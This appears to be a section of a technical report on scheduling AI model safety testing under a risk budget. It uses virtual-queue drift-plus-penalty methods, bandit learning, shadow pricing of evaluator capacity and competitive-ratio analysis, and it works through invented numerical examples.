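The following figures are invented. One request arrives each week. Releasing the model is worth 1, and an untested release has a 0.10 chance of being unsafe. Testing reduces that chance to 0.01. It also reduces the value by 0.3, which accounts for evaluators' time, delay and the value lost when a model fails. The long-run limit is an average of 0.02 unsafe releases a week.

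| Action | Value | Risk | Score | Change in *Q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release untested | 1 | 0.10 | *V* − 0.10*Q* | +0.08 |
| Test, release if it passes | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.7*V* − 0.01*Q* | −0.01 |
| Hold | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.02 |

Testing scores higher than releasing untested when 0.09*Q* is greater than 0.3*V*, which means when *Q* exceeds 3.33*V*. Holding scores higher than testing only when *Q* exceeds 70*V*.

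With *V* at 0.1, testing starts once *Q* is above 0.333. *Q* begins at zero, and each untested release adds 0.08, so the company makes five untested releases in a row and *Q* reaches 0.40. Seven tested requests bring it down to 0.33, just below the threshold, so the next model goes out untested. From then on, each untested release is followed by eight tested requests. The average risk over each nine-week cycle is (0.10 + 8 × 0.01) / 9 = 0.02, exactly the budget.

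With *V* at 1, the threshold is 3.33, and the company releases 42 models untested before it tests one. It then settles into the same pattern of one in nine.

In these two cases, *V* therefore affects how much debt the company accumulates at first, but not the eventual share of untested releases. The general bound allows a debt of about 5.1 when *V* is 0.1 and about 50 when *V* is 1. The actual peaks are only 0.41 and 3.41, because testing is available and stops the debt from growing long before the scheduler would hold a release.

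The first year looks like this, against a budget of 1.04 expected unsafe releases:

| Policy | Untested releases | Requests tested | Total value | Expected unsafe releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test everything | 0 | 52 | 36.4 | 0.52 |
| *V* = 0.1 | 10 | 42 | 39.4 | 1.42 |
| *V* = 1 | 43 | 9 | 49.3 | 4.39 |
| Test nothing | 52 | 0 | 52.0 | 5.20 |

With *V* at 1, the company exceeds its annual budget more than fourfold, even though it follows the rule exactly. The excess is a one-off, so the average approaches 0.02 a week over time, but it takes about 33 years to come within 10% of the budget. With *V* at 0.1 it takes about four years, which is still a long time for a company whose models become obsolete in months.

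### How much value the rule gives up

In the example, the best steady policy that respects the budget tests eight requests in nine and earns an average of 0.733 a week. Neely proves that drift-plus-penalty comes close to the best possible average without knowing in advance what that policy is:

average value ≥ best average value − *B*/*V*,

where *B* is half the largest value that (risk − budget)² can take. Here *B* is ½ × 0.08² = 0.0032. The shortfall is then at most 0.032 a week with *V* at 0.1, and 0.0032 with *V* at 1.

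The proof compares the scheduler with an imaginary one that ignores the debt and chooses among actions in fixed proportions for each kind of request. These are the best proportions that keep average risk within the budget. The real scheduler picks the highest-scoring action every week, so its score is at least as high as the imaginary one's. The debt term in the imaginary scheduler's drift is zero or negative on average. Summing over the weeks and dividing by *V* gives the result.

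*Achieving Utility-Delay-Reliability Tradeoff in Stochastic Network Optimization with Finite Buffers* (2015) explains that as *V* increases, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/*V*, while the average backlog grows in proportion to *V*. In release scheduling, that backlog includes the risk debt. Neely's 2014 paper combines the two effects. To get both value and risk within a small error of their targets, the scheduler sets *V* to 1 divided by that error, up to constant factors, and waits a time proportional to *V*², so halving the error takes four times as long.

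The limit on total estimated risk needs none of the following assumptions, but the value result needs all of them:

- Each week's requests are independent of earlier weeks and follow the same probability law, though the scheduler need not know that law.
- Some policy can meet the budget, and the possible values and risks are not so extreme that their averages break down.
- The scheduler knows the value and risk of each option when it chooses.
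- It finds the action with the best score. If it can only come within *C* of the best, the possible shortfall grows to (*B* + *C*)/*V*.

Independence is the least realistic of these assumptions, because launches cluster and a flagship model leads to a series of fine-tunes. *Stochastic Optimization for Markov Modulated Networks* (2009) adapts virtual queues to conditions that follow a Markov process, in which the next state depends on the present one.

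Neely's 2010 paper assumes no probability law and uses a different benchmark. It divides time into blocks of *N* weeks and compares the scheduler with a planner who sees every arrival within a block in advance but must meet the budget in each block. The scheduler's average value falls short of this planner's by at most an amount that grows with *N* and shrinks with *V*. In the example, that amount is 0.0032 × *N*/*V*. Against a planner who sees 13 weeks ahead, the possible loss is a tolerable 0.04 a week with *V* at 1. With *V* at 0.1 it is 0.42, more than half of all the value the company could obtain. A small *V* therefore limits risk more tightly but weakens the guarantee on value, which matters most when arrivals are unpredictable. A later section considers requests that arrive in the worst possible order.

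These results mostly concern averages, but a company goes through only one run. *A Probabilistic Sample Path Convergence Time Analysis of Drift-Plus-Penalty Algorithm* (2015) studies how long a single run takes to come close to the best result with high probability. Even a guarantee for a single run would not determine the number of unsafe releases, because the account records only estimated chances. With *V* at 0.1, the company expects 1.42 unsafe releases in its first year but has roughly a one-in-six chance of three or more.

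### An application to model updates

Nobody appears to have applied drift-plus-penalty to release decisions. The nearest application is RCCDA, a method for deciding when to retrain a model whose input data keeps changing. For instance, an image classifier trained on photographs loses accuracy when it starts to receive drawings. Retraining helps but uses computing power, and the owner must keep average use below a limit.

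*RCCDA* (Piaseczny, Shisher and colleagues, 2025) uses a virtual queue, described as a "debt accumulator", which rises by the resources each update uses and falls by the allowed average every period. The system retrains when the expected improvement, multiplied by a weight *V*, exceeds a threshold that rises with the debt. The budget limits resource use, not safety risk, but the decision has the same structure as releasing a model untested, because both use up an average allowance for an immediate gain.

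Each experiment ran the method for 250 periods, allowed updates in an average of one period in ten, and compared the method with four simpler policies. On one set of images that changed in sudden bursts, the method averaged 72.8% accuracy, compared with 67.4% for the best simpler policy and 64.0% for updating at random times. When the images changed at random moments, its lead was about 12 points. With slower changes the lead was often small, and in one case only 0.3 points, far less than the variation between runs. The update rate moved towards the limit of one in ten as the experiments went on.

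The ideal rule depends on how much an update will help in the next period, which nobody can know. Piaseczny and colleagues use a rough guess instead, based on how far the model's error is above its lowest level so far and how fast it is rising. Their theorem on staying within the budget assumes a perfect guess, and they name the guess as a possible weakness, but the method worked well with the rough guess in the experiments.

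That success transfers only partly to safety. In RCCDA, the cost of an update is known and only its benefit is uncertain, so a bad guess wastes an update but the account still records the cost correctly. A release scheduler has to enter an estimate of risk in the account, and that estimate can be wrong. If every estimate is half the true risk, the account will show the company meeting its limit while it releases twice as many unsafe models as it intended. A later section covers such errors.

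RCCDA also does well partly because it updates in bursts, with several updates soon after a sudden change and few in quiet periods. That is a sensible way to use computation, but a burst of untested releases is harder to defend.

### Knowingly releasing untested models

The main objection to a risk budget is that it lets a company knowingly release untested models. With *V* at 1, the company in the example releases 42 untested models in a row. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them is unsafe is about 99%. Even with *V* at 0.1, there is a 41% chance that at least one of the first five releases is unsafe. Careful testing in later years lowers the average risk but doesn't help anyone harmed in the first year.

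Even under a hard gate, testing everything in the example still produces about one unsafe release every two years. But this does not answer much of the objection, which is that the company could have found most of the unsafe models and chose not to look.

Skipping a test in the example saves 0.3 and adds 0.09 to the expected number of unsafe releases. The company therefore gains 0.3/0.09 = 3.33 in value for each additional unsafe release, when an ordinary release is worth 1. Under the rule, *Q*/*V* settles near this ratio, which mathematicians call a Lagrange multiplier, without anyone setting it. So a budget of 0.02 makes sense here only if an unsafe release does less harm than the loss of three or four ordinary ones. That is absurd for the harms that developers' safety policies describe, such as thousands of deaths. The company should lower the budget to 0.01 or less, which leaves no room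 for regular untested releases.

A risk budget looks much better when requests differ in risk. Suppose the large requests described above alternate with small ones, which are worth as much and cost as much to test, but have a risk of 0.002 untested and 0.0002 tested. Testing everything gives an average value of 0.7 and a risk of 0.0051 a week. With a budget of 0.006 and *V* at 0.1, the scheduler releases four large models untested at the start, then tests every large one and releases every small one untested. The average value rises to 0.85. The gain is now about 167 per additional expected unsafe release, fifty times as much as before. That may still be too little to justify the added risk of a catastrophic harm, but it could be enough for a modest and reversible one.

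The untested large releases at the start remain a problem in both examples, and the method itself causes them. When *Q* is zero, risk has no effect on the score, so the scheduler picks the option with the highest value, however dangerous. Risk affects its choices only after earlier releases have raised *Q* above zero.

Reducing *V* shortens the initial run but cannot remove it. It also causes trouble of its own if it goes too far. For the original example, with one kind of request:

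| *V* | Untested releases at the start | Repeating pattern afterwards | Average value in that pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 1 untested, 8 tested | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 1 untested, 8 tested | 0.73 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1 untested, 8 tested | 0.73 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 1 untested, 1 held, 6 tested | 0.65 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 1 untested, 4 held | 0.20 |

In the last row, the company never tests anything. It releases one model untested, holds the next four while the debt falls, and then repeats the cycle. Average risk is still exactly 0.02. A manager who kept lowering *V* because it seemed cautious would end up with more untested releases, one in five instead of one in nine. In this example, a *V* of about 0.01 gives the shortest possible initial run without losing value to unnecessary holds. The right figure will differ for other companies and depends on the unit in which the company measures value.

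A better remedy for the initial run of untested releases is to start *Q* above zero. Raising the starting *Q* lowers the limit on total risk by the same amount, so a company that starts at the highest level *Q* can reach will never exceed its cumulative budget. With *V* at 1 and a starting *Q* of 3.41, the company tests its first eight requests, releases the ninth untested and continues in that pattern. In the first year it makes five untested releases instead of 43, and expects 0.97 unsafe releases, just under the budget of 1.04. Total value falls from 49.3 to 37.9 because the company no longer gains from the early untested releases.

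The debt in the account can still fall later. If no requests arrive for six months, it falls by 0.52, and the scheduler will then release six or seven models in a row without testing them. A company can prevent this by raising the account's minimum in the formula from zero to a chosen level, and the proof of the risk limit still holds.

A separate ceiling on *Q* is also useful. *Achieving Utility-Delay-Reliability Tradeoff* notes that the standard method bounds the average queue length but assumes queues can be infinitely long. A company can rule out any action that would take the debt above, say, 0.4. In the example, this limits the initial run to five untested releases even with *V* at 1, so a poorly chosen *V* does less damage.

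A cap on the risk of any one release is needed to prevent a single reckless release. The changes above don't prevent one, because the account treats one model with a 10% chance of being unsafe the same as fifty with a 0.2% chance each. With a cap of 0.05, the large models in the mixed example always need testing, including at the start, while the small ones can still be released untested. The budget is also needed, because a hundred small models released in one week would each pass the cap but together carry a risk of 0.2.

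Counting unsafe releases also gives the same weight to a model that leaks private data as to one that helps someone build a weapon. Neely's method allows any number of limits, each with its own virtual queue, so a company could set a separate limit for each type of harm. The score then subtracts *Q* × risk for each type. This stops a company from taking more biological risk because it is below its privacy limit.

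Even a separate account is unsuitable for the most severe harms. An average limit works only if good weeks can make up for a bad one, and no number of safe releases offsets a mass-casualty attack. The limit would also have to be tiny, perhaps one unsafe release in 100,000, and tests cannot measure probabilities that small, so the account would rely on guesses. A hard gate would not make those probabilities measurable either, but it would ensure that no tests are skipped for lack of evaluators.

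The two rules are compatible. The company first removes every action that the gate or the caps forbid, then applies the score to the rest. A hold is always allowed, so the bound on the debt is unaffected. The value guarantee also still applies, but its benchmark is now the best policy that obeys the same prohibitions.

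## Requests whose pattern is unknown or changing

The methods for keeping to a risk budget work without a forecast of future requests, but they require the scheduler to know the value and risk of each of this week's options. A company with few test records can only guess at both, and a new kind of model can make even good records misleading. The easiest case is when requests follow a fixed pattern that the company has not yet learned.

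### A price for testing time

Suppose a company has bought 104 days of work from an outside testing firm for the year, an average of 2 a week. One request arrives each week, and each takes the firm 5 days to test. When a request arrives, the company can estimate how much harm testing it would avoid, but it doesn't know whether testing later requests would avoid more.

The company can set an internal price per day and use the firm only when the expected benefit exceeds the price of 5 days. At the end of each week, it updates the price:

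new price = max(price + step × (days used − 2), 0).

The price rises when the company uses up the contract too fast and falls when it has days to spare, so the company finds the right price without knowing how the benefits are spread. With a step of $1,000, each test raises the price by $3,000, and each week without a test lowers it by $2,000. If the benefits are spread evenly between $0 and $100,000, the price settles near $12,000 a day. A test then costs $60,000, and 40% of requests are worth more than that, so the rises and falls cancel out (0.4 × 3,000 = 0.6 × 2,000). Testing 40% of requests also uses exactly 2 days a week.

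Finding the right price uses up part of the contract. If the price starts at zero, the company tests too freely, and by the time the price reaches $12,000 it has used about 12 more contract days than planned, so the contract would run out about six weeks early. Starting from a reasonable guess avoids most of this.

Balseiro, Lu and Mirrokni (2020), in *The Best of Many Worlds*, analyse a family of such rules called dual mirror descent ("dual" is the mathematical term for prices of this kind). The family includes the rule above and a version that changes the price by a percentage instead of a fixed amount. They measure regret, the value lost compared with a planner who sees every request in advance. If requests are independent draws from one unknown distribution, and the total allowance grows in proportion to the number of requests *T*, the regret is at most of order √*T*. With four times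 as many requests, the bound on total regret doubles and the bound per request halves. No method can achieve a better order without further assumptions.

Drift-plus-penalty uses the same idea. Dividing its score by *V* gives value − (*Q*/*V*) × risk, so *Q*/*V* is the weight on risk and 1/*V* is the step size for updating that weight.

The theorem assumes that the company knows a request's benefit and testing time before it decides, and that unused capacity can be saved for later. Contract days and computing credits may work that way, but an idle week of the company's own evaluators' time is lost. The length of the queue is a better basis for the price of evaluators' time.

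### Learning what a test is worth

The benefit of testing a request depends on how likely it is to be unsafe, which the company learns mainly by testing similar requests. Mathematicians call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine, because a player learns about a machine's payouts only by playing it. In the version called "bandits with knapsacks", each play also uses up a limited resource.

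*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) describes the usual approach, which is to learn the value of each unit of the resource and combine it with optimistic estimates. These estimates assume that a test is as useful as the data allow. After only ten clean tests of one type of request, the highest risk consistent with the results is still large, so testing more of them looks worthwhile. After 100, that risk is small, and the scheduler moves on to other types unless the possible harm is very large.

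For release decisions, the same upper estimate of risk should also count against releasing the model untested, because optimism about the model itself would be dangerous. *Near-Optimal Online Deployment and Routing for Streaming LLMs* (Li and Li, 2025) studies a service that can run only a few language models at once while new ones keep appearing. Its method deploys promising new models and learns from how well they answer users' queries. That may be reasonable when the worst outcome is a poor answer, but a release scheduler has to learn from tests before the public uses the model.

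Li and Li also show how much new models slow down learning, since each one takes up a slot while the service estimates its quality. Their method's regret over *T* queries is of order *T*^(2/3), and they prove that no method can improve on that order. Ignoring constants, a million queries give a loss of about 10,000, compared with 1,000 for a method whose regret is of order √*T*.

*Drift-Aware LLM Routing with Sparse Contexts and Shared Budgets* (Lee and Wong, 2026) studies a system that learns which language model should answer each query while keeping to several budgets at once. When nothing changes, the system's shortfall against a benchmark policy is bounded at order √*T*. The benchmark is a policy given the true average quality and cost of each choice, but it must keep to the budget at every step, so it is easier to match than a planner who can save capacity for a busy period. The bound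 assumes that only a few recorded features of a query matter and that the system checks a random share of queries on every available model. The bound doubles if that share falls to a quarter of its original value.

Balseiro and colleagues point out that regret in bandit problems must also grow with the number of options, because the learner has to try each one. The company in the running example receives 273 requests a year. If it sorts them into 30 types, it will see about nine of each on average, too few to learn much about any one type.

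### Types of request that nobody tests

A scheduler that skips low-priority requests gets no evidence about whether their priority should be low. This problem, known as selective feedback, arises when a company exempts small updates or models below a compute threshold, but not under a hard gate that requires full tests for every request.

Lykouris and Weng study this problem in content moderation, where people can review only a small share of posts. For each new post, software decides whether to keep or remove it and whether to send it to the review queue. A reviewer can later correct the decision. If a mistake isn't corrected, a harmful post that was kept does harm for as long as people look at it, and a harmless post that was removed is unavailable to people who would have looked at it.

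When the risks are known, a good rule is for the software to send a post for review if the loss that a review could prevent, multiplied by a fixed weight, is at least as large as the number of posts of the same type already waiting. The longer the queue, the larger the preventable loss must be. In one example, a post arrives every minute and the reviewer handles one every two minutes. Sending no posts for review causes twice the loss of the benchmark, which reviews half of them without delay. Sending every post causes at least a third more loss than the benchmark, because the queue grows until most reviews come too late.

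Optimistic estimates can fail badly when the risks are unknown. In Lykouris and Weng's counterexample, half of the text posts and 95% of the videos are harmful. Videos lose their audience much sooner, so the rule gives them less priority, and the text queue is always longer. Reviewers always work on the longest queue, so they almost certainly never review a video, however many arrive. The software therefore has no data on videos, estimates their average harm as zero, and keeps them all.

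The rule uses optimistic estimates for videos, but it counts only a review's benefit for the post in question, not what the result would reveal about later videos. Lykouris and Weng fix this by adding a priority queue for learning. When estimates for a type of post are too uncertain to decide whether to keep or remove it, the software sends one such post to this queue, which holds at most one post at a time. They prove that the average loss per post from learning then approaches zero as more posts arrive.

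For releases, the equivalent of videos might be minor updates that always lose out to flagship models. A learning queue limited to one update would take little time. But Lykouris and Weng assume that reviewers are always right and that the risk of each type never changes, so their software can stop sampling once its estimate is precise. A release scheduler can't rely on either assumption. It should keep testing some low-priority requests, chosen at random, for as long as it exempts the rest. If evaluators pick requests that look suspicious, they will overestimate the risk of the others, and if they pick easy ones, they will underestimate it.

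Random testing takes little capacity in the running example, but it produces evidence slowly. The company receives about 208 minor requests a year. Testing one in ten takes about 5 team-weeks, or 1% of annual capacity. If all 21 tests are clean, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 14% on the share that would fail, which is too high to be reassuring. Lowering that bound below 2% would take 149 clean tests, or about seven years at that rate. Testing all the minor requests would use only one of the ten teams, so the capacity saved by exempting them hardly seems worth the uncertainty.

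Adding evaluators doesn't always make it faster to learn the pattern. Wu (2026), in *Gaussian Process Bandits for AI System Optimization with Selectively Verified Feedback*, considers a limited number of trusted checks that are informative only for some kinds of case. If those cases are rare, even a plan that uses few checks may take a long time, because suitable cases have to arrive first. Suppose that one minor request in 50 changes a biology safeguard, and that the company sees about four of these a year. It would need about five years to collect 20 results, even if it tested every one. Wu's mathematics assumes a known list of possible patterns, and most of the experiments use artificial data.

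### Letting chance set some priorities

Random selection can also help a company find out whether thorough testing prevents problems after release. Simply comparing thoroughly and lightly tested models could mislead, because evaluators may cut tests short in the same busy months when developers rush their work. Lightly tested models might then have more faults for both reasons.

*Learning Treatment Effects during Resource Allocation via Priority-Queue Randomization* (Lee, Sundberg and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same difficulty in public services such as housing. A lottery assigns each applicant to one of several priority queues, and applicants in greater need have better odds of joining a higher-priority queue. Staff then serve the highest queue first, and each queue in order of arrival. If arrival times are unrelated to people's outcomes after adjusting for their recorded characteristics,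 the analyst can correctly estimate the effect of help by comparing those who got it with those who didn't. Otherwise the analyst can compare people by assigned queue, but this measures the effect only on people for whom the queue determined whether they got help.

Lee and colleagues used records of 2,317 people from a county housing programme, with simulated outcomes. Designs that still gave most places to those at highest risk measured the effect almost as precisely as a plain lottery. When they added a hidden cause that affected both arrivals and outcomes, it biased the simple comparison but not the comparison by queue.

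For model releases, the lottery should cover only requests that the rules would allow to skip full testing, since nobody should leave a flagship model's biology tests to chance. The outcome measured would also have to be fairly common, such as faults that users report, because catastrophic failures are far too rare for a company with a few hundred releases a year to detect a difference. The method also doesn't work if every request eventually gets full tests, because it compares treated cases with untreated ones, regardless of when treatment happened.

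### A temporary surge

The rate at which requests arrive can change even if the risk of each request does not. A shadow price on capacity can handle some of these changes. Balseiro and colleagues prove that regret stays at order √*T* when requests follow a regular seasonal pattern, and close to that order when the influence of past requests fades with time. But in their model, unused capacity can be saved for the busy season, which isn't possible with evaluators' time.

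Suppose that the company's incoming work rises from 9 to 12 team-weeks per week for ten weeks, perhaps because several products launch together. Its 10 teams fall behind by 2 team-weeks each week and end the surge with 20 team-weeks of extra backlog. When incoming work returns to 9, the teams have only 1 team-week to spare each week, so they need another 20 weeks to catch up, which they do 30 weeks after the surge began.

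An extra team helps much more during the surge than after it. In this table, total delay is the extra backlog added up over all the weeks it lasts, leaving out the backlog that the company normally carries:

| Extra team | Largest extra backlog (team-weeks) | Weeks from start of surge to recovery | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 30 | 300 |
| For the 10 weeks after the surge | 20 | 20 | 200 |
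| For the 10 weeks of the surge | 10 | 20 | 100 |

The company pays for the same ten team-weeks in the last two rows, but it avoids twice as much delay by adding the team immediately. Contractors who take ten weeks to hire and brief will miss the surge, so it may be worth paying them to be on call.

If surges come too close together, the backlog never clears. When a new surge starts every 25 weeks, the teams have 15 weeks between surges and clear only 15 of the 20 team-weeks of backlog, so each surge leaves the company another 5 team-weeks behind. The average load is then 1.02, although most weeks look normal.

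*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) examines how much a defender can gain by timing its effort better. It treats the known security flaws in a piece of software as a queue. A flaw joins when someone discovers or creates it, and leaves when the defenders patch it or an attacker exploits it. The defenders have a fixed maintenance budget and incur a penalty each time they change their rate of work. A learning algorithm adjusts the patching rate over time. Yun and colleagues prove that its regret, meaning how much worse it does than a defender who knows how the system behaves, is close to the lowest possible.

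One study tested an adaptive policy by replaying the history of more than 4,000 flaws in open-source projects. Flaws arrived in bursts, and some took so long to patch that they affected the backlog long after they were discovered. With the same overall budget, the adaptive policy reduced the average number of open flaws by over 90% compared with existing practice. In other numerical experiments, it cut successful attacks by up to 55% compared with fixed strategies.

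Reordering alone does not reduce the total work waiting, so much of the gain presumably comes from moving effort from quiet periods to busy ones, and perhaps from starting with flaws that are quick to patch. A company whose evaluators are busy 90% of the time has little effort to move, unless it can hire by the week. The replay also doesn't measure the quality of verdicts, because patching a flaw doesn't involve a verdict.

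### How much history to trust

When the risk of each request changes too, old test results become a poor guide to current risk. The common remedy is a sliding window, which uses only the latest results. A short window contains few tests, so chance affects the estimate more, while a long one still includes results from when the risk was different.

As an illustration, the company tests four requests of one type each week. Their true risk has risen by 0.05 percentage points a week and is now 6%. The typical error of an estimate from the window, in percentage points, is:

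| Window (weeks) | Error from chance | Error from old data | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 3.2 | 0.3 | 3.2 |
| 26 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| 52 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 104 | 0.9 | 2.6 | 2.7 |

A year is the best of these windows, but its estimate is still typically off by a third of the true risk. With faster change or more tests, a shorter window would do better. Another remedy is to restart, discarding all old results at fixed intervals or after a sign of change.

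Theorems about such methods usually measure change with a variation budget, *V*. It is the sum of all the changes in the true averages over the whole period, whether they come as one jump or as a slow drift. A jump from 2% to 10% adds 0.08, for instance. In the version by Lee and Wong, each change in the averages can distort the estimates for as long as it takes the window to pass it, so the loss from old data is at most the window length times *V*. With the best window, the part of the bound that comes from change is of order

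*T*^(2/3) × *V*^(1/3).

If the total change is eight times as large, this loss doubles and the best window is a quarter as long. If *V* stays fixed while the number of requests grows, the loss per request still shrinks towards zero. But if change continues at a steady rate, *V* grows along with *T*, and the bound on the loss per request stops shrinking. The guarantee then only limits how far the scheduler falls behind the benchmark, and that limit may be too loose to be useful.

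A company that keeps changing its training methods is in that position. It also has far less data than Lee and Wong had when they tested their method on 4,800 artificial queries, with sudden changes after 1,600 and 3,200. The method used a window of 700 queries, checked 28% of them on every model, and obtained 97–98% of the value that a system with perfect knowledge would have achieved. The company in the running example takes more than two and a half years to receive 700 requests.

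### When the risk account lags behind

An outdated estimate matters most when a company uses it to decide which models may skip testing. Suppose the company releases one untested model a week and estimates the risk of these models from the past 26 weeks of random tests on similar models, at one test a week. The true risk then jumps from 2% to 10%. After 13 weeks, half of the 26 tests date from before the jump, so on average the estimate is 6%.

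The estimate starts 8 percentage points too low and catches up after 26 weeks, so the average error is about 4 points. The company should expect 2.6 unsafe releases among the 26 in that period, but its recorded estimates add up to about 1.6. The virtual-queue bound still holds for the recorded risk, which leaves out about one expected unsafe release.

In practice, the lag can be worse. With one test a week, the estimate moves in steps of nearly 4 points, and there is a 25% chance that the first 13 models tested after the jump all pass. A 13-week window would halve the average error in the account but make each estimate even less reliable.

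A developer knows when it has adopted a new architecture or training method, whereas the scheduler in these theorems has to discover every change from the data. After such a change, the developer should restart the risk estimate for the affected models and keep it high until test results justify lowering it. Lee and Wong similarly recommend a wider margin of error for new models until enough results arrive. In this example, resuming full tests on the day of the change would have prevented most of the unrecorded risk.

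Some changes come from outside, such as a new jailbreak that works on many existing models. The company may learn of these only from a rise in failed tests or from users' reports. It could detect them sooner by lowering the number of failures needed to trigger a restart, but this would also cause more false alarms and more testing.

After a restart, the company must also decide how quickly to spend its extra testing effort. *Optimal Resource Allocation for ML Model Training and Deployment under Concept Drift* (Beytur, Vikalo and colleagues, 2025) studies a similar choice for the computing budget used to retrain a model after its data suddenly changes. Spending at the maximum rate immediately and then stopping is best only if a situation that has already lasted a long time is likely to end soon. If it is likely to last even longer, saving some of the budget can be better. The paper assumes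 that the only harm from delay is lower accuracy, so its result is a weak argument for postponing safety tests.

### Fewer, larger updates

A company can also make fewer risky decisions by releasing less often. *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control* (Zhou, Li and Zhu, 2026) considers a system that produces a new candidate at regular intervals, such as a model that recommends medical treatments. An update counts as unsafe if the new version performs worse on average than the one it replaces. The aim is to maximize average performance over time while keeping the expected number of unsafe updates within a budget.

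In this theory, waiting makes an update safer because the expected improvement grows in proportion to the wait, while random variation grows only with the square root of the wait. For example, if the variation is twice the expected improvement over one period, a new version has a 16% chance of being worse than the old one after four periods, but only a 2.3% chance after 16. Four updates, one every four periods, would therefore include 0.63 unsafe updates on average, compared with 0.02 for a single update after 16 periods. The drawback is that people use an old version for longer.

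The method sets the whole schedule in advance. It uses past training runs to estimate how well each version will perform and how likely each possible replacement is to be worse. It then searches for the best schedule that fits the risk budget. Updates are frequent when improvement is steady and further apart when it is slow or erratic. Each tenfold cut in the risk budget adds a roughly constant amount to the waiting time, at least for long schedules.

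The experiments used simulated data and a large trial of stroke treatments. In the simulation with the clearest improvements, with a budget of 0.01 unsafe updates, the best fixed interval obtained 53% of the gain from updating every time, and the new method obtained 82%. Its lead over a simpler rule, which chose the timing freely but gave every update the same risk, never exceeded 6 percentage points. Most of the benefit therefore came from choosing when to update rather than from dividing the risk unevenly.

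Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their budget counts harmful updates but not how much harm they do, and that errors in the estimated risks could put a schedule over its true limit. Their setup also has no testing queue, and the schedule does not depend on what the latest version can do. A company could still use their idea of skipping small updates. If the company in the running example combined its minor requests in pairs, and a pair needed no more testing than a single request, its load would fall from 0.90 to 0.85 and the average wait from 4.0 weeks to about 2.7. Urgent safeguard fixes should remain separate.

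Waiting may instead increase the risk from dangerous capabilities. A model that outperforms its predecessor on every measure can be unsafe because it is also better at finding security flaws. The longer a developer waits between releases, the larger the jump in ability is likely to be. Evaluators can then learn less from comparing the new model with the previous one, and the prior probability that the new model is unsafe rises.

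## Worst-case and strategic requests

Learning from past requests works only if future ones resemble them. Some guarantees don't need this assumption because they hold for adversarial arrivals, meaning requests in any order, including the worst. A bad order may occur by chance, but people who submit requests can also learn the scheduling rules and respond to them.

Without an assumed probability distribution for requests, regret may grow as fast as the number of requests, so theorists often use the competitive ratio instead. This is the share of the best result possible in hindsight that a rule guarantees for any sequence of requests. Many papers report the inverse, so a published ratio of 5/4 means a share of 80%.

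### Saving tests for requests that may never come

Suppose a company can run ten tests in a quarter. Ten requests arrive first, and testing any one of them avoids harm worth 1. Then either nothing else arrives, or ten more requests arrive for which a test is worth 5. If the company spends *x* tests on the early requests, it obtains these shares of the hindsight optimum:

- *x*/10 if nothing else arrives
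- (*x* + 5 × (10 − *x*))/50 = 1 − 0.08*x* if the valuable requests arrive.

| Tests spent early | Share if nothing follows | Share if valuable requests follow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 5 | 50% | 60% |
| 5.6 | 56% | 56% |
| 10 | 100% | 20% |

The two shares are equal, at about 56%, when *x* is about 5.6. No rule can guarantee more, because the two futures look identical until the early requests are over, and running more or fewer than 5.6 tests by then lowers one of the shares. The company can't run 0.6 of a test, so it would choose between five and six at random, and the 56% guarantee would hold on average.

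If a later test is worth *M* times as much as an early one, the best guaranteed share is

1/(2 − 1/*M*).

This is 67% when *M* is 2, and it never falls below half, however large *M* becomes. The guarantee is lower when there are more levels of value. It drops to 38% if a third group of ten requests worth 25 each might follow, and to 12% with ten levels, each worth five times the last.

Airlines have the same problem when they sell cheap seats before they know how many passengers will pay full fare. *Toward Robust Revenue Management* (Ball and Queyranne, 2009) analysed it without demand forecasts. According to *On Policies for Single-leg Revenue Management with Limited Demand Information* (Ma and Simchi-Levi, 2018), booking limits achieve the best possible ratio by raising the standard for acceptance as seats run out. A company with ten tests would likewise stop testing low-value requests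 after the fifth or sixth test and save the rest for higher-value ones. But *Prophet Inequality with Correlated Arrival Probabilities, with Application to Two Sided Matchings* (2019) notes that no fixed ratio can be guaranteed when there are arbitrarily many types of customer.

Knowing even a little about future requests helps a lot. *Revenue Management with Limited Demand Information* derives the best fixed booking limits for a seller who knows only the lowest and highest possible demand in each class. If the company in the example is sure of at least three valuable requests, it can use about 2.5 tests early and guarantee 80%. A product roadmap could provide that minimum.

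A forecast is less certain than a minimum, but the company can still use one if it limits the loss from a wrong prediction. *Single-Leg Revenue Management with Advice* (2022) studies policies that guarantee a chosen fraction of the best revenue possible in hindsight. If the company expects the valuable requests to arrive and uses only four tests early, it gets 68% of that revenue if they do arrive and 40% if they don't.

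Under a hard gate, models that don't get a test have to wait, and the company loses value. If the company releases them untested instead, the missing 44% is harm that testing could have prevented.

### When nobody knows what a test is worth

In a bandit problem, the learner finds out what an action is worth only by taking it, unlike an airline, which knows the fare before it accepts a booking. *Adversarial Bandits with Knapsacks* (Immorlica, Sankararaman and colleagues, 2018) studies a version in which an opponent chooses the reward and resource use of every action in every round. The learner must stop when any resource runs out.

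The simplest example from Immorlica and colleagues also has two futures. The budget covers half the rounds. Each round of spending earns ½ in the first half of the period, and either 1 or nothing in the second. They compare the learner with a planner who uses the best fixed mix of actions, which must be the same in both halves. The learner can guarantee at most 80% of that planner's reward, by spending 80% of the budget in the first half. The formula above would give 67%, since *M* is 2, but it uses a stronger benchmark, a planner who can save the whole budget for the second half.

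Even against that benchmark, the guaranteed share over *T* rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/log *T* in the worst case, and provably no algorithm can improve on that order. The result is worse against a planner who can change actions at will. In one example, no algorithm obtains more than a share of *B*²/*T*, where *B* is the budget. With 273 requests in a year and enough capacity to test five, that share is about 9%.

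*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) points out that if the learner only has to compete with the best single action, picking one action at random and repeating it forever does about as well in the worst case as any algorithm can. Using this easier benchmark would hide the problem, so a guarantee is hard to interpret without knowing its benchmark.

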